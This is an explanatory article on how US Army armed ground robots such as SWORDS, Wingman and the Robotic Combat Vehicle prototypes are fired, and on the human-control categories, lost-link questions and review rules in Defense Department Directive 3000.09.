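# Human authorization of lethal fire on armed US Army ground robots

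## Armed ground robots and the degrees of human control

A robotic combat vehicle (RCV) is an uncrewed ground vehicle that can carry weapons and that soldiers drive and fire from inside another vehicle, the control vehicle. A radio or cable connection, the control link, carries video to the soldiers and their commands back to the robot. The US Army built several RCV prototypes, which it wanted to send ahead of its crewed armour. They were to scout, deter ambushes by escorting crewed fighting vehicles, and guard the flanks of armoured formations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). The Secretary of the Army's slogan for the idea was "no blood for first contact", meaning that a machine should take the risk soldiers normally take when a unit first runs into the enemy (Lacdan, 2024, *Army advances human-machine integration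 tests to enhance, fight with combat units*).

The Army stopped developing the Robotic Combat Vehicle before it reached production. A 2019 plan had three sizes: a light vehicle of up to 10 tons that the Army was prepared to lose, a medium one, and a heavy one of 20 to 30 tons that could defeat any enemy armoured vehicle then known. By March 2024 the Army had replaced these with a single design on a common chassis. A year later industry sources heard that Textron's Ripsaw 3 had won the competition to build it. On 1 May 2025 Major General Glenn Dean, who ran the Army's ground combat programmes, told staff by email that development would stop. In Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*, an Army source said the service still needed such robots but did not want to choose a single vendor "and pay almost $3 million per copy". Later that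 month, the Congressional Research Service interpreted the decision as a shift towards something cheaper rather than the end of the idea.

### The steps of an engagement

An armed ground robot may carry a machine gun in a remote weapon station, a powered mount with cameras that someone aims and fires from elsewhere. Soldiers call an attack with such a gun an engagement, and it has six steps. A person can do all six, and software can do most of them. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy usually cited as Directive 3000.09, lists the jobs that software may do in a weapon whose targets a person still chooses.

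| Step | At the road | What software may do while a person still picks the target |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that something has come into view | Search the video and pick up the truck |
| Identify | Work out what it is and whose it is | Label the truck and point it out to the operator |
| Decide | Choose this truck as the thing to shoot at | Nothing; the choice stays with the operator |
| Aim | Lay the gun on the truck and follow it | Track the truck |
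| Fire | Release the burst | Time the shot, once the operator has chosen the truck |
| Assess | See whether the truck has stopped and whether to fire again | The list, which is open-ended, has no entry for this |

Engineers use the term "aided target recognition" for software that does the first two steps for an operator. The Pentagon's scheme depends entirely on the third step, target selection, which is closer to the second than it looks in the table. The glossary defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". Software can therefore identify the truck as a *potential* target without having selected it. The box that the software draws round the truck on the screen is a suggestion, and the soldier selects the truck simply by pressing the box.

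Every definition in this section comes from the text that took effect on 25 January 2023. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update, as Senator Gallego (2026) noted in a letter to the defense secretary a week later. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline at early September. A newer version may define these terms differently.

### Who picks the target

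Keep the robot, the gun and the road the same, and change only who picks the target.

In remote operation, a soldier in the control vehicle watches the road on a screen, sees the truck, swings the gun onto it and fires. The directive calls such a vehicle a "remotely operated platform", one "actively controlled by an operator who is not physically on the platform". This definition specifies where the operator is but not how the gun works, so a remotely operated vehicle could carry a weapon from any of the categories that follow.

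In a more automated version, software analyzes the video and marks the truck. The soldier looks, judges the truck hostile and selects it, and the software then keeps the gun on the truck and times the burst. This is a semi-autonomous weapon system, which the Department of Defense defines as a weapon "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Even with very capable software, the weapon stays in this category as long as "operator control is retained over the decision to select" what it shoots at.

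In the next case, the software finds the truck, selects it as a target and opens fire. The soldier only watches, but can press a button to stop the gun. This is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. Its design must let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon has malfunctioned.

In the final case, no soldier watches the screen. Someone switches the gun on, and from then on the software chooses what to shoot, so the gun is an autonomous weapon system without supervision. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". This definition also covers the supervised gun, although people often describe supervised weapons as halfway between manual and autonomous. Older texts have "human operator" in the definition. Human Rights Watch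 (2023) pointed out that the 2023 version drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes no difference here.

Even in the last case, people decided where to place the robot, which road to point it at and when to switch it on. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), on US policy towards lethal autonomous weapons, stresses that the "human judgment" the directive requires for every such weapon means human involvement in how, when, where and why to use it, and does not require manual control. The primer also notes that the categories depend on the operator's role and take little account of how advanced the machine is. A fairly old and simple weapon can therefore fall into the most autonomous category. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone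 that could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself from the early 1990s.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most public argument about these weapons uses three phrases that do not appear in the directive. A human is "in the loop" if a person must act before each engagement, "on the loop" if the machine acts unless a person stops it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can do either. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, respectively.

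The match is only rough. If three trucks halt together at the bend, the soldier may select them as a group, with one act, and the software may then decide the order and timing of firing. The weapon is still semi-autonomous, but a person has acted once for three engagements. The meaning of "in the loop" also varies with the speaker. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, describes a revised US targeting doctrine in which the phrase means that "a human initiates actions". In the same report, a Pentagon official says a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". A soldier who switched on the road gun and walked off would arguably meet both descriptions, even if nobody chose the truck as a target.

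Under the glossary, a soldier may select a particular formation of tanks as a group, but not "a general class of targets or a specific type of target". The soldier could therefore select the three trucks at the bend, but not "any truck on this road". Just Security finds the limit unclear and questions whether it allows categories as broad as "any armored vehicle", though the glossary's exclusion of general classes seems to rule that out. Its other example is harder. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The glossary doesn't cover whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. The same problem would arise at the road if a truck drove out of sight behind a hill and a truck of the same type then came back. The gun's software would have to judge whether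 this was the truck the soldier chose, and if it judged wrongly, it would in effect have picked a target itself.

The same hardware can also fit two categories, because a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets without the operator. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and Just Security reports that the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which would put the human in the loop. Outsiders cannot easily check such claims. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones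 had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputed. On the road gun, the difference between the second version and the fourth might be a software setting, but a weapon with an autonomous mode may need approval from three top defense officials, while a purely semi-autonomous one does not.

### Driving and firing

These categories do not depend on how the robot moves. A robot that drives itself across country carries a semi-autonomous weapon if its gun fires only at targets a soldier has selected, while a robot that needs a human driver carries an autonomous weapon if its software chooses the targets. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, such as self-driving supply trucks.

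The two kinds of autonomy have also progressed separately. Driving across broken ground has proved hard. According to the Congressional Research Service, an official said after the Army assessed off-road driving software in June 2024 that industry was "nowhere near where people think". Finding a truck in a video is a different technical problem, so failure at one is little evidence of failure at the other.

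Driving and firing are linked by the workload of the soldiers in the control vehicle. In an exercise in July 2024, a cavalry platoon ran four RCVs from two control vehicles and concluded that it needed a third, which it had when it repeated the exercise that September. Lacdan quotes an Army colonel as saying that some robots still take two soldiers each and that the Army is working towards one soldier controlling many robots. Better driving software would help the Army get there, but it would also leave one soldier responsible for several guns, with less time to look at each possible target, even if the firing software did not change.

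### What the gun does when the link fails

A soldier controls an RCV's gun by radio from another vehicle. If the link is cut, the soldier at once loses the view of the road and the ability to fire or stop the gun. Enemies jam radio links to cause this loss, a tactic soldiers call communications denial. A tank crew whose radio fails can no longer hear orders from outside or report what it sees, but it can still fight because its sights, commander and firing controls are all inside the tank.

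The effect of a lost link on the road gun depends on the version of the gun and on when the link fails. If the link fails before the soldier has chosen a target, a remotely operated or semi-autonomous gun has nothing it may shoot at, and the truck drives past. If it fails just after the soldier has selected the truck, a semi-autonomous gun could still fire on it and stay within its definition. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives onto its target and explodes, could keep chasing a target the operator had already selected after the data connection dropped. But without the link, the soldier can no longer call off the shot if, say, a bus pulls alongside the truck. The loss is a worse kind of problem for the operator-supervised gun, because the soldier supervises it over the link. Unless its designers have made it stop when the link fails,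 it becomes the unsupervised gun of the fourth version without anyone having decided that it should.

Engineers call what a robot is designed to do when it loses contact with its operator its lost-link behaviour. The Department of Defense treats the loss of contact as foreseeable and includes both jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon "failure". It adds in its glossary that keeping the risk of failure acceptable "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A robot that stops firing whenever an enemy jams it can't shoot bystanders, but it can't shoot the enemy either. The Congressional Research Service notes that much of the appeal of autonomous weapons is the expectation that they could keep working where communications fail. Armies, arms makers and their critics disagree about whether a weapon whose operator can no longer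 see the road or command it should hold its fire, finish attacking the truck the soldier had already chosen, or start choosing trucks itself.

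## How a soldier fires the weapon on a robotic combat vehicle

The fullest public account of a crew firing one of the Army's armed robots comes from Wingman, a programme that put a machine gun on an uncrewed Humvee. The first troops to operate the robot, a crew of soldiers and a crew of Marines, fired the gun on a range at Fort Benning, Georgia, during the week of 22 October 2018. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) records how they worked and what they complained about.

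### One shot from Wingman

Five people rode in the control vehicle, which was also a Humvee. The driver and the vehicle commander sat in front. Behind them, one person drove the robot and a gunner controlled its weapon. The fifth stood in the roof hatch with a long-range scouting sensor. Thomas Udvare, the programme's deputy chief, described this layout in an Army magazine in January 2018. At Fort Benning, an engineer was the driver and the troops took the other four places.

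The Army teaches its crews to detect, identify, decide, engage and assess, where "engage" covers both aiming and firing. On Wingman, detection could start with the robot's cameras or with the sensor in the hatch. The sensor operator measured the distance to a possible target with a laser, and a symbol for the target appeared on the other crew members' displays. The commander and the gunner then studied the live video to identify the target. The commander labelled it friendly or hostile by working through several menus by hand, which the crews found so slow that they wanted the sensor operator to be able to label targets.

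The commander then authorized the engagement. Only the gunner could move the gun, a restriction the designers imposed for safety. The gunner steered it with a handle while watching video from the weapon's sight, armed it with a switch on the same handle, and pulled the trigger. So two people had to act before the gun fired, and neither could do the other's part. Afterwards the crew looked at the target again to decide whether to keep shooting. The range exposed its targets for 50 seconds, and the crew had to do everything from detection to the last round in that time. One comment from the troops was that "most firefights are over in 10s".

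Gunners had to use a second hand or let go of the joystick to reach the arming switch. They also disarmed the gun after every engagement, as they would with any weapon, which the engineers had not planned for. When a gunner disarmed the gun and then squeezed the palm switch to move it, the weapon station entered a "surveillance mode" that raised the barrel while the camera stayed level. Gunners saw their picture jump, and sometimes the gun jerked upward as they took off the safety. The station was working as designed, but the engineers later disabled the mode on the vehicle.

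Conditions on the range were easy because the troops fired live rounds only from a stationary robot and did not come under fire. An Army safety memo restricted live fire on the move, so the engineers chocked the robot's wheels whenever the gun was loaded.

### The Navy's targeting software

Software was supposed to do much of the gunner's aiming. In 2016 the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren Division joined Wingman with a targeting system called the Autonomous Remote Engagement System (ARES). According to *Outcomes from the First Wingman Software-in-the-Loop Integration Event* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2017), ARES searched the video for possible targets, turned the gun towards a spot that another sensor had reported ("slew-to-cue"), and kept the gun pointed at a target once the user had selected it. The user pulled the trigger and could still adjust the aim.

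The Navy's engineers wanted a computer on the robot to track targets partly because of the radio delay. Video takes time to reach the control vehicle, and the gunner's commands take time to return, so a gunner who steers by hand is aiming at where a moving truck was a moment ago. If the computer follows the truck, the corrections don't have to cross the radio link, and the gunner only has to decide when to fire.

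At Fort Benning the troops practised with these aids in a simulator, but the engineers did not activate them on the real robot. Slew-to-cue had a fault in elevation and did not point the gun accurately. Both crews liked the aids and asked for them on the real vehicle, and gunners wanted to lock the gun onto a target instead of holding it there by hand. The live firing therefore shows how a crew shoots with almost no help from software, and that week's only evidence of how a crew behaves with the software running comes from the simulator.

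ARES came out of a wider research programme, Supervised Autonomous Fire Technology, which had a more ambitious plan. Its software would find and track a target, work out how to hit it, and show the operator a picture. If the operator gave permission to fire, the software would fire the gun. If it lost track of the target after getting permission, the operator would have to approve again before it could fire. The planners wanted troops to "fight at the speed of machines" by leaving them only the decision to engage.

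This would still be a semi-autonomous weapon under the 2023 definitions, but under the plan the robot, rather than the gunner, would trigger the shot. The plan also allowed "future-time engagements", in which a soldier could approve a target some time before the gun fired at it. In the meantime, the target could surrender or a civilian could walk up to it. Schaefer and colleagues listed two conditions for cancelling a shot, a lost track and fire towards people who were not hostile. The second would help only if the software could recognise such people.

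### From SWORDS to the Javelin

Wingman came in the middle of a line of armed prototypes that began with much smaller machines.

| Date | Robot | Weapons | Who fired, and from where |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | SWORDS, three small robots sent to Iraq | M249 light machine gun | One soldier with a portable control unit; no known shot in combat |
| October 2018 | Wingman, an uncrewed Humvee | 7.62 mm machine gun | A gunner in a second Humvee, once the commander had authorized it |
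| Summer 2020 | Four converted M113 personnel carriers | 7.62 mm machine guns | Soldiers in two modified Bradley fighting vehicles |
| June 2021 | RCV Light | Machine gun, grenade launcher, Javelin anti-tank missile | A crew in a modified Bradley |
| 30 June 2021 | RCV Medium | XM813 cannon, M240 machine gun | Contractors at a control station in a modified Bradley |

*Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006), written by the manufacturer's and the Army's project managers, describes the first of these robots. It was a Talon, a robot that troops already used for bomb disposal, with a gun mount on top. One soldier drove the robot and fired its gun, an arrangement that Dean and Zecca called "Gunner in the Loop". At the Army's request, the makers disabled firing on the move because the gun mount was not stabilized. They also made the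 soldier follow a set sequence to arm and then fire the gun.

The evidence indicates that no SWORDS robot ever fired in combat. The Army sent three to Iraq in June 2007 and, according to *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), stopped the trial before they had fired a shot. Shay, an Army officer, was arguing against armed ground robots in a Naval War College paper. He also quoted Duane Gotvald, an Army project official, who had told *Popular Mechanics* that an infantry division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty, but that the robot "has not yet been used with this weapon in combat". Gotvald's statement covers only the time before he made it, but Shay, writing in October 2010, reported no shot either.

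It is less clear why the robots did so little. In National Defense's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, an executive of the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, said senior Army leaders had safety worries and had put the robots in fixed positions. He asked why, in that case, the Army did not "just put it on a tripod". In April 2008, newspapers and websites picked up a story that the robots had turned on their own side. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) reported that the robots had aimed at American soldiers before the Army withdrew them. But it quoted the Army official behind the story, Kevin Fahey, as saying only that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move." Engadget's *Armed robots not pulled from Iraq after all* soon carried a correction in which Fahey said SWORDS was still deployed.

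None of the software that Dean and Zecca described could pick a target, so a fault in the gun mount or its controls is a much more likely explanation than the robot targeting soldiers on its own, though a gun that moves by itself is still dangerous. A decade later, Wingman's gunners had a milder version of this problem when their gun jerked because of a mode that nobody had told them about.

In 2020 the Army moved from one robot to a platoon. Lacdan (2020) reported in *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* that soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division at Fort Carson, Colorado, used two Bradleys with touchscreen crew stations to control four M113s that stood in for the planned RCVs. Each Bradley held six soldiers. Brigadier General Richard Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, called the robots' ability to spot enemy positions "exceptional".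 He was praising the cameras and the soldiers who watched them, because the developers did not plan to add target recognition software until the next phase.

The purpose-built prototypes fired the following summer. Coffman told Roque, in *Live-fire testing with US Army robotic combat vehicles begins*, that in June 2021 crews used a modified Bradley to fire the light robot's machine gun and grenade launcher and to launch a Javelin. The Norwegian company Kongsberg Defence & Aerospace made the weapon station. The medium robot fired on 30 June at Fort Dix, New Jersey. An Army engineer told Smythe (2021), in *DEVCOM Engineers test RCV-M at Fort Dix*, that nobody had tested the system outside a laboratory before. The gunners were contractors from Booz Allen Hamilton, working under Army range officers. They tested whether the turret worked on the vehicle and how widely its rounds scattered, but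 not how a soldier would judge a target.

By then the Army also wanted software to do more of the searching for targets. After the live firing, Coffman discussed aided target recognition with Warrior Maven, a defense news site. In the site's paraphrase, the robots could "find, identify and acquire targets" themselves. People still decided whether to shoot, according to the article. The Army has published much less about how crews divided the work on these prototypes than it did about Wingman. The reports show that someone in the Bradley fired the weapons, but not whether a commander had to approve each shot first.

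### Arming and firing as separate signals

On both SWORDS and Wingman, the gunner had to arm the weapon before firing it. If a gun needs separate signals to arm and fire, a stuck button or garbled radio message that produces only one of them will not set it off.

The logic is easiest to follow in Kongsberg Defence & Aerospace's patent *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement*, filed in October 2022 and granted in April 2024. Kongsberg supplied equipment for both the light and the medium prototypes, and the patent refers to robotic combat vehicles, but no published source says that the Army used this design.

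In Kongsberg's design, the gun fires only if three signals reach its fire control computer together. The soldier's control panel sends the *enable* signal, which allows the system to operate, and the *arming* signal, which makes a particular weapon ready. These two signals travel separately, and the arming signal passes through dedicated hardware at both ends. The targeting software on the robot sends the *trigger* signal, which fires the weapon.

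An engagement begins when the soldier sends the enable signal. The software then scans an area and reports anything it classifies as a threat with enough confidence. It locks onto the target and sends the soldier a request to fire, with information such as still images, the type of threat and a map showing friendly forces. The soldier approves by sending the arming signal, which also selects a gun or a missile. Before firing, the software checks that it has stayed locked on the same target, that the approval arrived in time, and that nothing else in the system changed while it was waiting. Then it notifies the soldier and sends the trigger signal.

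If, for example, each signal had a 1 in 100 chance of appearing by mistake during some period, and the faults were independent, the chance of all three appearing by mistake at once would be 1 in 1,000,000. But once the soldier has enabled and armed the gun, two of the signals are already present, and a false trigger signal alone would fire it, so the chance rises to 1 in 100. Separate signals therefore protect people best when the gun is not supposed to be firing, which is a good reason to disarm it between targets. The troops at Fort Benning did this, and Kongsberg's procedure also lets the soldier withdraw the arming signal after each engagement.

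The signals are also less independent than the wiring suggests. The software that sends the trigger signal also supplies the pictures and labels the soldier uses to decide whether to arm the gun. If it labels a farm truck as a military one and the soldier believes the label, all three signals will arrive correctly and the gun will fire at the truck. Kongsberg calculates that at least two independent units would have to fail in the same interval for the gun to fire unintentionally. That may well be right for electrical and software faults, but a mistaken identification is a different kind of failure because the soldier intends the shot.

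### What Army officials said about who fires

Army officials consistently said that a person would decide whether to fire. In January 2018 Udvare wrote that armed ground robots required "a Soldier-in-the-loop in order to pull the trigger". Around the same time he told the Army's news service that "for the foreseeable future, you will always have a Soldier in the loop" (*Wingman program developing armed robotic vehicles to be controlled by soldiers*). On 6 August 2020 Coffman told reporters that "we don't want the machine deciding" and that the Army wanted "very specific rules of what that machine will and will not do".

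These statements of intent differ in how far they commit the Army. Udvare's first statement is the most specific, because it covers pulling the trigger as well as choosing the target. His second has a time limit and rests on a technical reason, that autonomous systems would not be "smart enough to be on their own for decades", which weakens as the technology improves. Coffman objected to machines deciding at all, and that objection would hold even if they became good at it. But software that fires after a soldier has approved the target would satisfy Coffman and break the rule in Udvare's article.

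*Army Robots Won't Use Lethal Force, But Will Still Increase Lethality*, a later National Interest article on the medium prototypes, used looser wording, saying that humans would act "in a command-and-control capacity" on lethal force. An officer who orders a platoon to attack acts in that capacity without choosing any of its targets, so the phrase does not make clear whether a human would choose the robot's targets. Udvare also wrote that the Wingman prototype complied with Directive 3000.09, but did not explain how the Army had checked.

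### What the gun does when the link drops

Little public information exists on what these robots do when they lose their radio link, and almost all of it concerns the crew's screen or the vehicle rather than the gun. For SWORDS, Dean and Zecca listed a change that made the operator aware of degraded communications, and a kill switch that let the operator shut the robot down once it had gone beyond its useful range. The switch would not help if the radio could no longer carry the command, and their briefing does not list an automatic shutdown of the gun. In electromagnetic tests, the robot had lost its video and experienced radio interference, though the testers recorded no safety problems.

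When the connection to Wingman dropped, the crew received an error message that didn't explain how to restore it. The troops asked for training on what to do, and the engineers promised a clearer message telling the crew to wait until the system reconnected. Schaefer and colleagues did not report whether a gun that was armed at that moment disarmed itself or stayed armed until the connection returned. They also did not say how the weapon station would respond if the link failed during a burst, before the gunner's command to stop arrived.

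Officials did not answer these questions in the published accounts of the M113 firing in 2020 or the RCV prototype firing in 2021 either. The Army may well have answered them in its own safety documents, since its test command was strict enough at Fort Benning to have the robot's wheels chocked. But an outsider cannot tell whether the gun on any of these robots would have been kept from firing.

The system in Kongsberg's patent continuously checks all three communication channels. A severe fault in any of them puts the gun into a safe state by switching off the corresponding signal. Kongsberg also proposes using two radios. A short-range radio carries video, while a more dependable one, which carries much less data, handles approvals and the emergency stop. A soldier who lost the live video could then still approve or stop a shot, but might have only still images on which to judge the target.

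Under the Navy programme's plan, permission to fire would lapse if the software lost sight of the target. But the robot's cameras can keep a truck in view after the radio has failed, and Schaefer and colleagues did not say whether a shot the operator had already approved would then go ahead.

### In the loop or on it

"In the loop" and "on the loop" usually describe a whole weapon, but here they are more useful for describing each step of the engagement.

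| Step | SWORDS, 2007 | Wingman live fire, 2018 | Kongsberg's design, one approval per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | In | In | On |
| Identify | In | In | In, checking the software's label |
| Decide | In | In; the commander | In |
| Aim | In | In; the gunner | On |
| Fire | In | In; the gunner | On, once the soldier has approved |
| Assess | In | In | In, using information the software sends |

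With SWORDS, a human was in the loop at every step. The same was true of Wingman when troops fired it at Fort Benning, although its targeting software would have put the human "on the loop" for detection and much of the aiming if the engineers had activated it. With the RCV prototypes of 2021, a human was probably in the loop for deciding and firing, since people in the Bradley operated the weapons, but too little detail has been published to classify the other steps.

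Kongsberg's design keeps the soldier in the loop at the most important point, the decision to fire. But the same patent describes another mode in which the soldier approves a limited engagement in advance, for example against "a class of objects in a predefined area", and the software finds and shoots the targets while the soldier watches. Kongsberg calls this "man-on-the-loop". The patent's title calls the engagement "semi-autonomous", but under the 2023 definitions approving a general class of targets does not count as selecting a target, so a weapon in this mode would be an autonomous weapon system.

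## What Directive 3000.09 requires of an armed ground robot

The Army may build and field a robot that chooses its own targets if senior Pentagon officials approve it first. The January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons or contain the phrase "human in the loop." In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still correcting "a number of news reports" that had described US policy as a prohibition. When Udvare promised a soldier in the loop on Wingman, he was describing the Army's plans, which the Army could have changed without breaking the directive if it had the right approvals.

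Directive 3000.09 explicitly covers armed ground robots, since its statement of purpose includes "armed platforms that are remotely operated". It excludes unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. A robot armed only with a machine gun still seems to be covered, even though its bullets are unguided munitions, because the directive regulates weapon *systems*, and the system here includes the gun mount, cameras and aiming software.

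Officials were still revising the directive's 2023 text in late September 2026, following the president's June order, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based on Washington Post reporting.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Paragraph 1.2.a, the directive's central rule, requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the rule mentions commanders as well as operators, the judgment need not come from the person watching the screen. For example, a commander who learns that only enemy trucks will use a certain road between midnight and two might have a soldier switch on an autonomous gun there for those two hours. Nobody looks at any truck before the gun fires,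 but the commander has judged when, where and against what to use force. The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate", so readers cannot tell from the directive whether this level of judgment is enough.

Critics have objected to this gap since the directive's first version in 2012. Human Rights Watch wrote that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level is or who will determine it. *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare 2023, Arms Control Association) says the undefined phrase had allowed officials to insist for years that the United States was not building "killer robots".

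US officials reply that they left the term open on purpose. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's surroundings. In an August 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government rejected any "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" and argued that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and situations, and even between the functions of a single weapon.

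It is reasonable that the directive does not require the same approval for every target an armed robot might face. A drone attacking at 30 metres a second from 300 metres away arrives in ten seconds, which leaves a soldier almost no time to study a picture of it. A truck approaching a roadblock may leave several minutes. If the directive required the same approval for both, drones would often hit the robot before a soldier approved fire, or soldiers would have to approve fire on trucks as quickly as on drones.

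The reply does not address the other half of the criticism, about who determines the level. When an autonomous weapon needs senior review, the officials who conduct the review must verify the level. When a weapon is exempt, the Army applies the standard to its own robot through its ordinary approvals. The department could also have kept the term flexible while giving examples, as it did in 2023 for "specific target group".

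Human Rights Watch would prefer that the directive require human *control*, because that word covers both the mental judgment and the physical act. It objected that the 2023 text drops several mentions of control. An unnamed Pentagon official told civil society groups at a January 2023 briefing that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment, and that it was "cleaner" to focus on judgment. If jamming cuts a robot's link a second after a soldier selects a truck as a target, the soldier has exercised judgment but has no control over what the gun does next.

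American negotiators have taken a similar position abroad. At UN talks in Geneva in early September 2026, US and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on the last day pressing for changes to a draft agreement on autonomous weapons. Adevărul reports that the provisions removed included one requiring a person to verify targets identified by AI before an attack. The directive's use of the word "appropriate" also avoids requiring a fixed check of this kind.

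### Limits on time and place

Paragraph 1.2.a(1) requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose a soldier selects a truck and allows the gun one minute to hit it on a particular stretch of road. If the truck drives behind a hill and out of that stretch, the gun has to stop the engagement or prompt the soldier for further instructions. It may not wait there for an hour and fire when a truck comes back.

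The 2012 version required a limit only on time. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a Center for a New American Security commentary on the new text, Scharre (2023) concluded that the Pentagon "cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography". Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. His conclusion follows from the wording, but the directive sets no maximum. A commander who wants a gun to cover a whole valley for a week has set limits, and a gun that stays within them complies with this rule.

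The rule does little about jamming for the same reason. It does not require operator input while a gun is within its limits, whether or not the gun has a link. A gun that reaches its limits without a link must stop, because it cannot receive that input.

### What the soldiers must be able to understand

The directive also regulates the screen and controls, which it calls the human-machine interface. Under paragraph 1.2.a(3), the interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

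Wingman's jerking gun and unhelpful lost-link message show why such rules matter. The 2012 text, which applied at the time, already required an understandable interface, but it did not mention making clear who does what, which would have helped with the jerking gun. The 2023 text also requires the services to certify that operators have been trained in the weapon's capabilities and tactics.

The Department of Defense adds a duty in paragraph 1.2.a(2) to use technology and data that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. Scharre connects this addition with deep learning, the method behind most modern image recognition, whose results are often hard to explain. If a robot's software labelled a farm truck as a military one, someone should be able to investigate why. That could be an engineer studying the records a week later, since the rule does not require the gunner to understand how the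 software reached its result before firing.

Software that uses AI must also follow the department's AI ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI. One principle, "governable", requires that people be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of Pentagon AI projects that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published on 14 October 2026. The office questioned officials from ten projects, some of which used AI to identify targets. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six tenets for responsible AI, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The survey does not show that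 any armed robot broke the rules, because some projects were at an early stage and the tenets come from a 2021 memo rather than from the directive. But it does suggest that senior reviewers could receive incomplete answers when they ask about monitoring and responsible AI.

### Testing before and after a robot enters service

Section 3 requires testing for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, so the Army would have to test even a robot whose gunner makes every decision. The requirement applies to every purchasing route, including the faster ones that normally involve less Pentagon oversight. The tests must be realistic, look for unanticipated behaviour, and show that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts. Jamming the radio link is an obvious way to adapt, so a test with a perfect link would leave out a condition the directive expects testers to consider.

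When engineers change a weapon after its first operational tests, the Department of Defense requires more testing to confirm that the change has not degraded critical safety features. Two technical terms determine how much. An "operating state" reflects the status of the system, and a "state transition matrix" shows which states the system can move between. For a robot's gun, the states might be safe, armed, firing and link lost. Each cell of the matrix would record whether the gun can pass directly from one state to another:

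| From / to | Safe | Armed | Firing | Link lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Armed | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Firing | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Link lost | Yes | No | No | – |

After this invented gun loses its link, it can only switch to safe. Suppose an update also let it go from "link lost" to "firing" so that it could finish attacking a target the soldier had already chosen. Only one cell in the table would change, from "No" to "Yes", but the Pentagon's director of operational testing could then order new operational tests of the whole system.

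The directive does not specify how often a robot may mistake a farm truck for a military one, or how many tests are enough. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but does not state those thresholds. Scharre welcomed the addition of this oversight role as a step towards settling how safe an autonomous weapon has to be.

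### Who signs the senior review

Paragraph 1.2.c requires senior review for autonomous weapons outside a short list of exemptions. Three officials must approve each weapon before formal development and three before fielding. Two officials serve at both stages, so four are involved.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
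| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations of the weapon, tactics and training show that they can |
| Limits and bystanders | The weapon stays within its time and area, or stops or asks; its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
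| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The reviewers must also check that the use of AI follows the department's principles and, before fielding, that soldiers have suitable training and controls they can understand. The new item on risks to non-targets requires reviewers to consider the robot together with its planned use. A gun that can't tell a military truck from a civilian one might pass review for use on a closed road behind a minefield but fail for use in a town.

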